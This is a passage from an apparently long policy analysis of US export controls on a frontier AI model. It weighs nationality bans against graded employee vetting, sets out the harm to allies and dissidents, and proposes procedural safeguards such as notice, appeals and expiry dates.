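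Vetting would be more thorough for people with more sensitive access. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watchlists. People who use unreleased models or test them for weapons-related abilities would face questions about "substantive contacts", such as regular travel to a country of concern or business ties there. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would go through something closer to a security clearance, with continuing checks.

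Grading the checks saves a lot of work. Suppose that a laboratory has 1,000 foreign employees, and that the three levels take 1, 20 and 200 hours per person. If 830 people need the first level, 150 the second and 20 the third, then

(830 × 1) + (150 × 20) + (20 × 200) = 7,830 hours

Giving everyone the deepest check would take 200,000 hours.

Supporters of a nationality ban doubt that any vetting is good enough. In January 2026 eleven US senators urged the energy secretary to bar Chinese citizens from the national laboratories. As New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* reports, they argued that Chinese law forces citizens to help the intelligence services. An engineer with a clean record could pass every check, and officials in Beijing could later coerce her by threatening her parents. Vetting is better at finding existing ties than at predicting future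 coercion. This objection is serious for the 20 people in the example who could take the weights, but much weaker for the other 980, who could do less damage even if coerced. A laboratory can also reduce the danger by requiring two people to approve any movement of weights, which would help against disloyal Americans too.

Individual vetting can also be unfair. A test for continuing contacts abroad will count against many immigrants whose only such contacts are calls home. Marine Corps Times reports that academics fear a repeat of the China Initiative, under which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and later dropped nearly all the charges. A former head of the Pentagon's security-vetting agency told the outlet that software should help human analysts judge context, not replace them.

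California law gives job applicants the right to request copies of some background reports. Khawam and Schnabel want Congress to make a narrow exception for sensitive AI jobs, because a company can't show a suspected spy the evidence against them. But under this exception, an innocent engineer mistaken for somebody else could not correct the mistake. An independent reviewer who can see the secret file would partly address this problem.

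No general exception covers Chinese nationals who need controlled technology, so the employer must apply for a licence for each person and keep them away from the controlled work while it waits. The government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals when the information falls under the stricter rules on military technology. Khawam and Schnabel accept that companies may have to exclude Chinese nationals from certain weapons-related tests, but not from the models in general.

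### Allies and people in excluded countries

Country rules exclude people because of governments they may not support and often could not vote out. An Iranian dissident loses access to Claude along with the Iranian intelligence services, and may have fewer ways round the block than they do. Since 2022 a general licence under US sanctions has let American companies offer Iranians a wide range of communication tools, such as social media and video calls, because the US government wanted to help them get round censorship. A similar exception for ordinary chatbots would be possible, although intelligence officers could use those too.

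The June order also cut off users in allied countries. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model and researchers had been studying it. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reports that Legion, the company that sued the US government, lost access for developers in Canada.

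Restricting foreign defenders' access can also harm Americans, because people in both groups use much of the same software. If a German engineer finds a flaw in a widely used web server, the repair also protects a hospital in Ohio. In the open letter against the order, security experts warned that it took the best tools from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

European politicians used the order to argue that Europe needs its own technology. The Center for European Policy Analysis reports that Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called it a "wake-up call", and that a European Commission spokesman said it underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty. The Commission had already proposed a package to strengthen European chips, cloud computing and AI earlier that month, and the order gave supporters of this policy a concrete example. Advisers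 quoted by Bracy and SC Media UK told companies to plan for the sudden loss of a model as they would for the failure of a cloud provider.

The case for exclusion is strongest when a hostile state could use the model for serious harm and a company can't tell that state's agents from other customers. American Action Forum, a US think tank, points out that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have used commercial models to improve their military abilities and cyberattacks. Its main example is a tool that Chinese military researchers built with Meta's Llama model. But anyone could download Llama, so no nationality check on a hosted service would have stopped the researchers.

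This argument could justify excluding Chinese military institutes, and perhaps accepting some harm to innocent people in China, but it gives much less reason to exclude Canada. At a summit in June, Howard Lutnick suggested giving "trusted partners" special access to the latest models. That would restore some of what allies lost, but CEPA warns that Washington could withdraw the privilege at any time.

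### Safeguards for a restriction

EFF wants AI rules to be no more burdensome than public safety requires. A narrow restriction on a model that is unusually good at hacking might require vetting for help with attacks but not for help with essays. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wants Congress to set a transparent and fair process. Khawam and Schnabel ask the government to publish a framework so that companies don't have to infer the rules from letters to their competitors.

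Giving notice is difficult when the danger is urgent. According to Just Security, the government does not publish "is informed" letters, so other companies may not learn what triggered one. Attackers could also learn how to use a jailbreak from a public explanation. The Commerce Department could act first, give the company the full technical evidence within a few days, and publish a summary that leaves out the dangerous details.

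The encryption cases offer a model for appeals. In 1999 the judges in Bernstein's case objected that officials could delay a licence indefinitely and that applicants had no right to go to court. They relied on *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, face prompt review by a judge and bear the burden of proof. Nobody knows whether courts would require these safeguards for access to an AI model, but Congress could. Individual users need something simpler, such as a specific reason for a refusal and a person with the power to reverse it.

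CDT proposes that providers destroy identity documents promptly after verifying someone's status. The provider could record the result and the date. Destroying the documents would make some appeals and investigations harder, but anyone who broke into the provider's systems would find far less data to sell.

An expiry date would make officials reconsider a restriction as the technology changes. If open-weight models catch up with frontier models within four to seven months, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated, an order on a new model could lapse after four months unless the Commerce Department showed that the model still gave attackers capabilities they could not get from models available for download.
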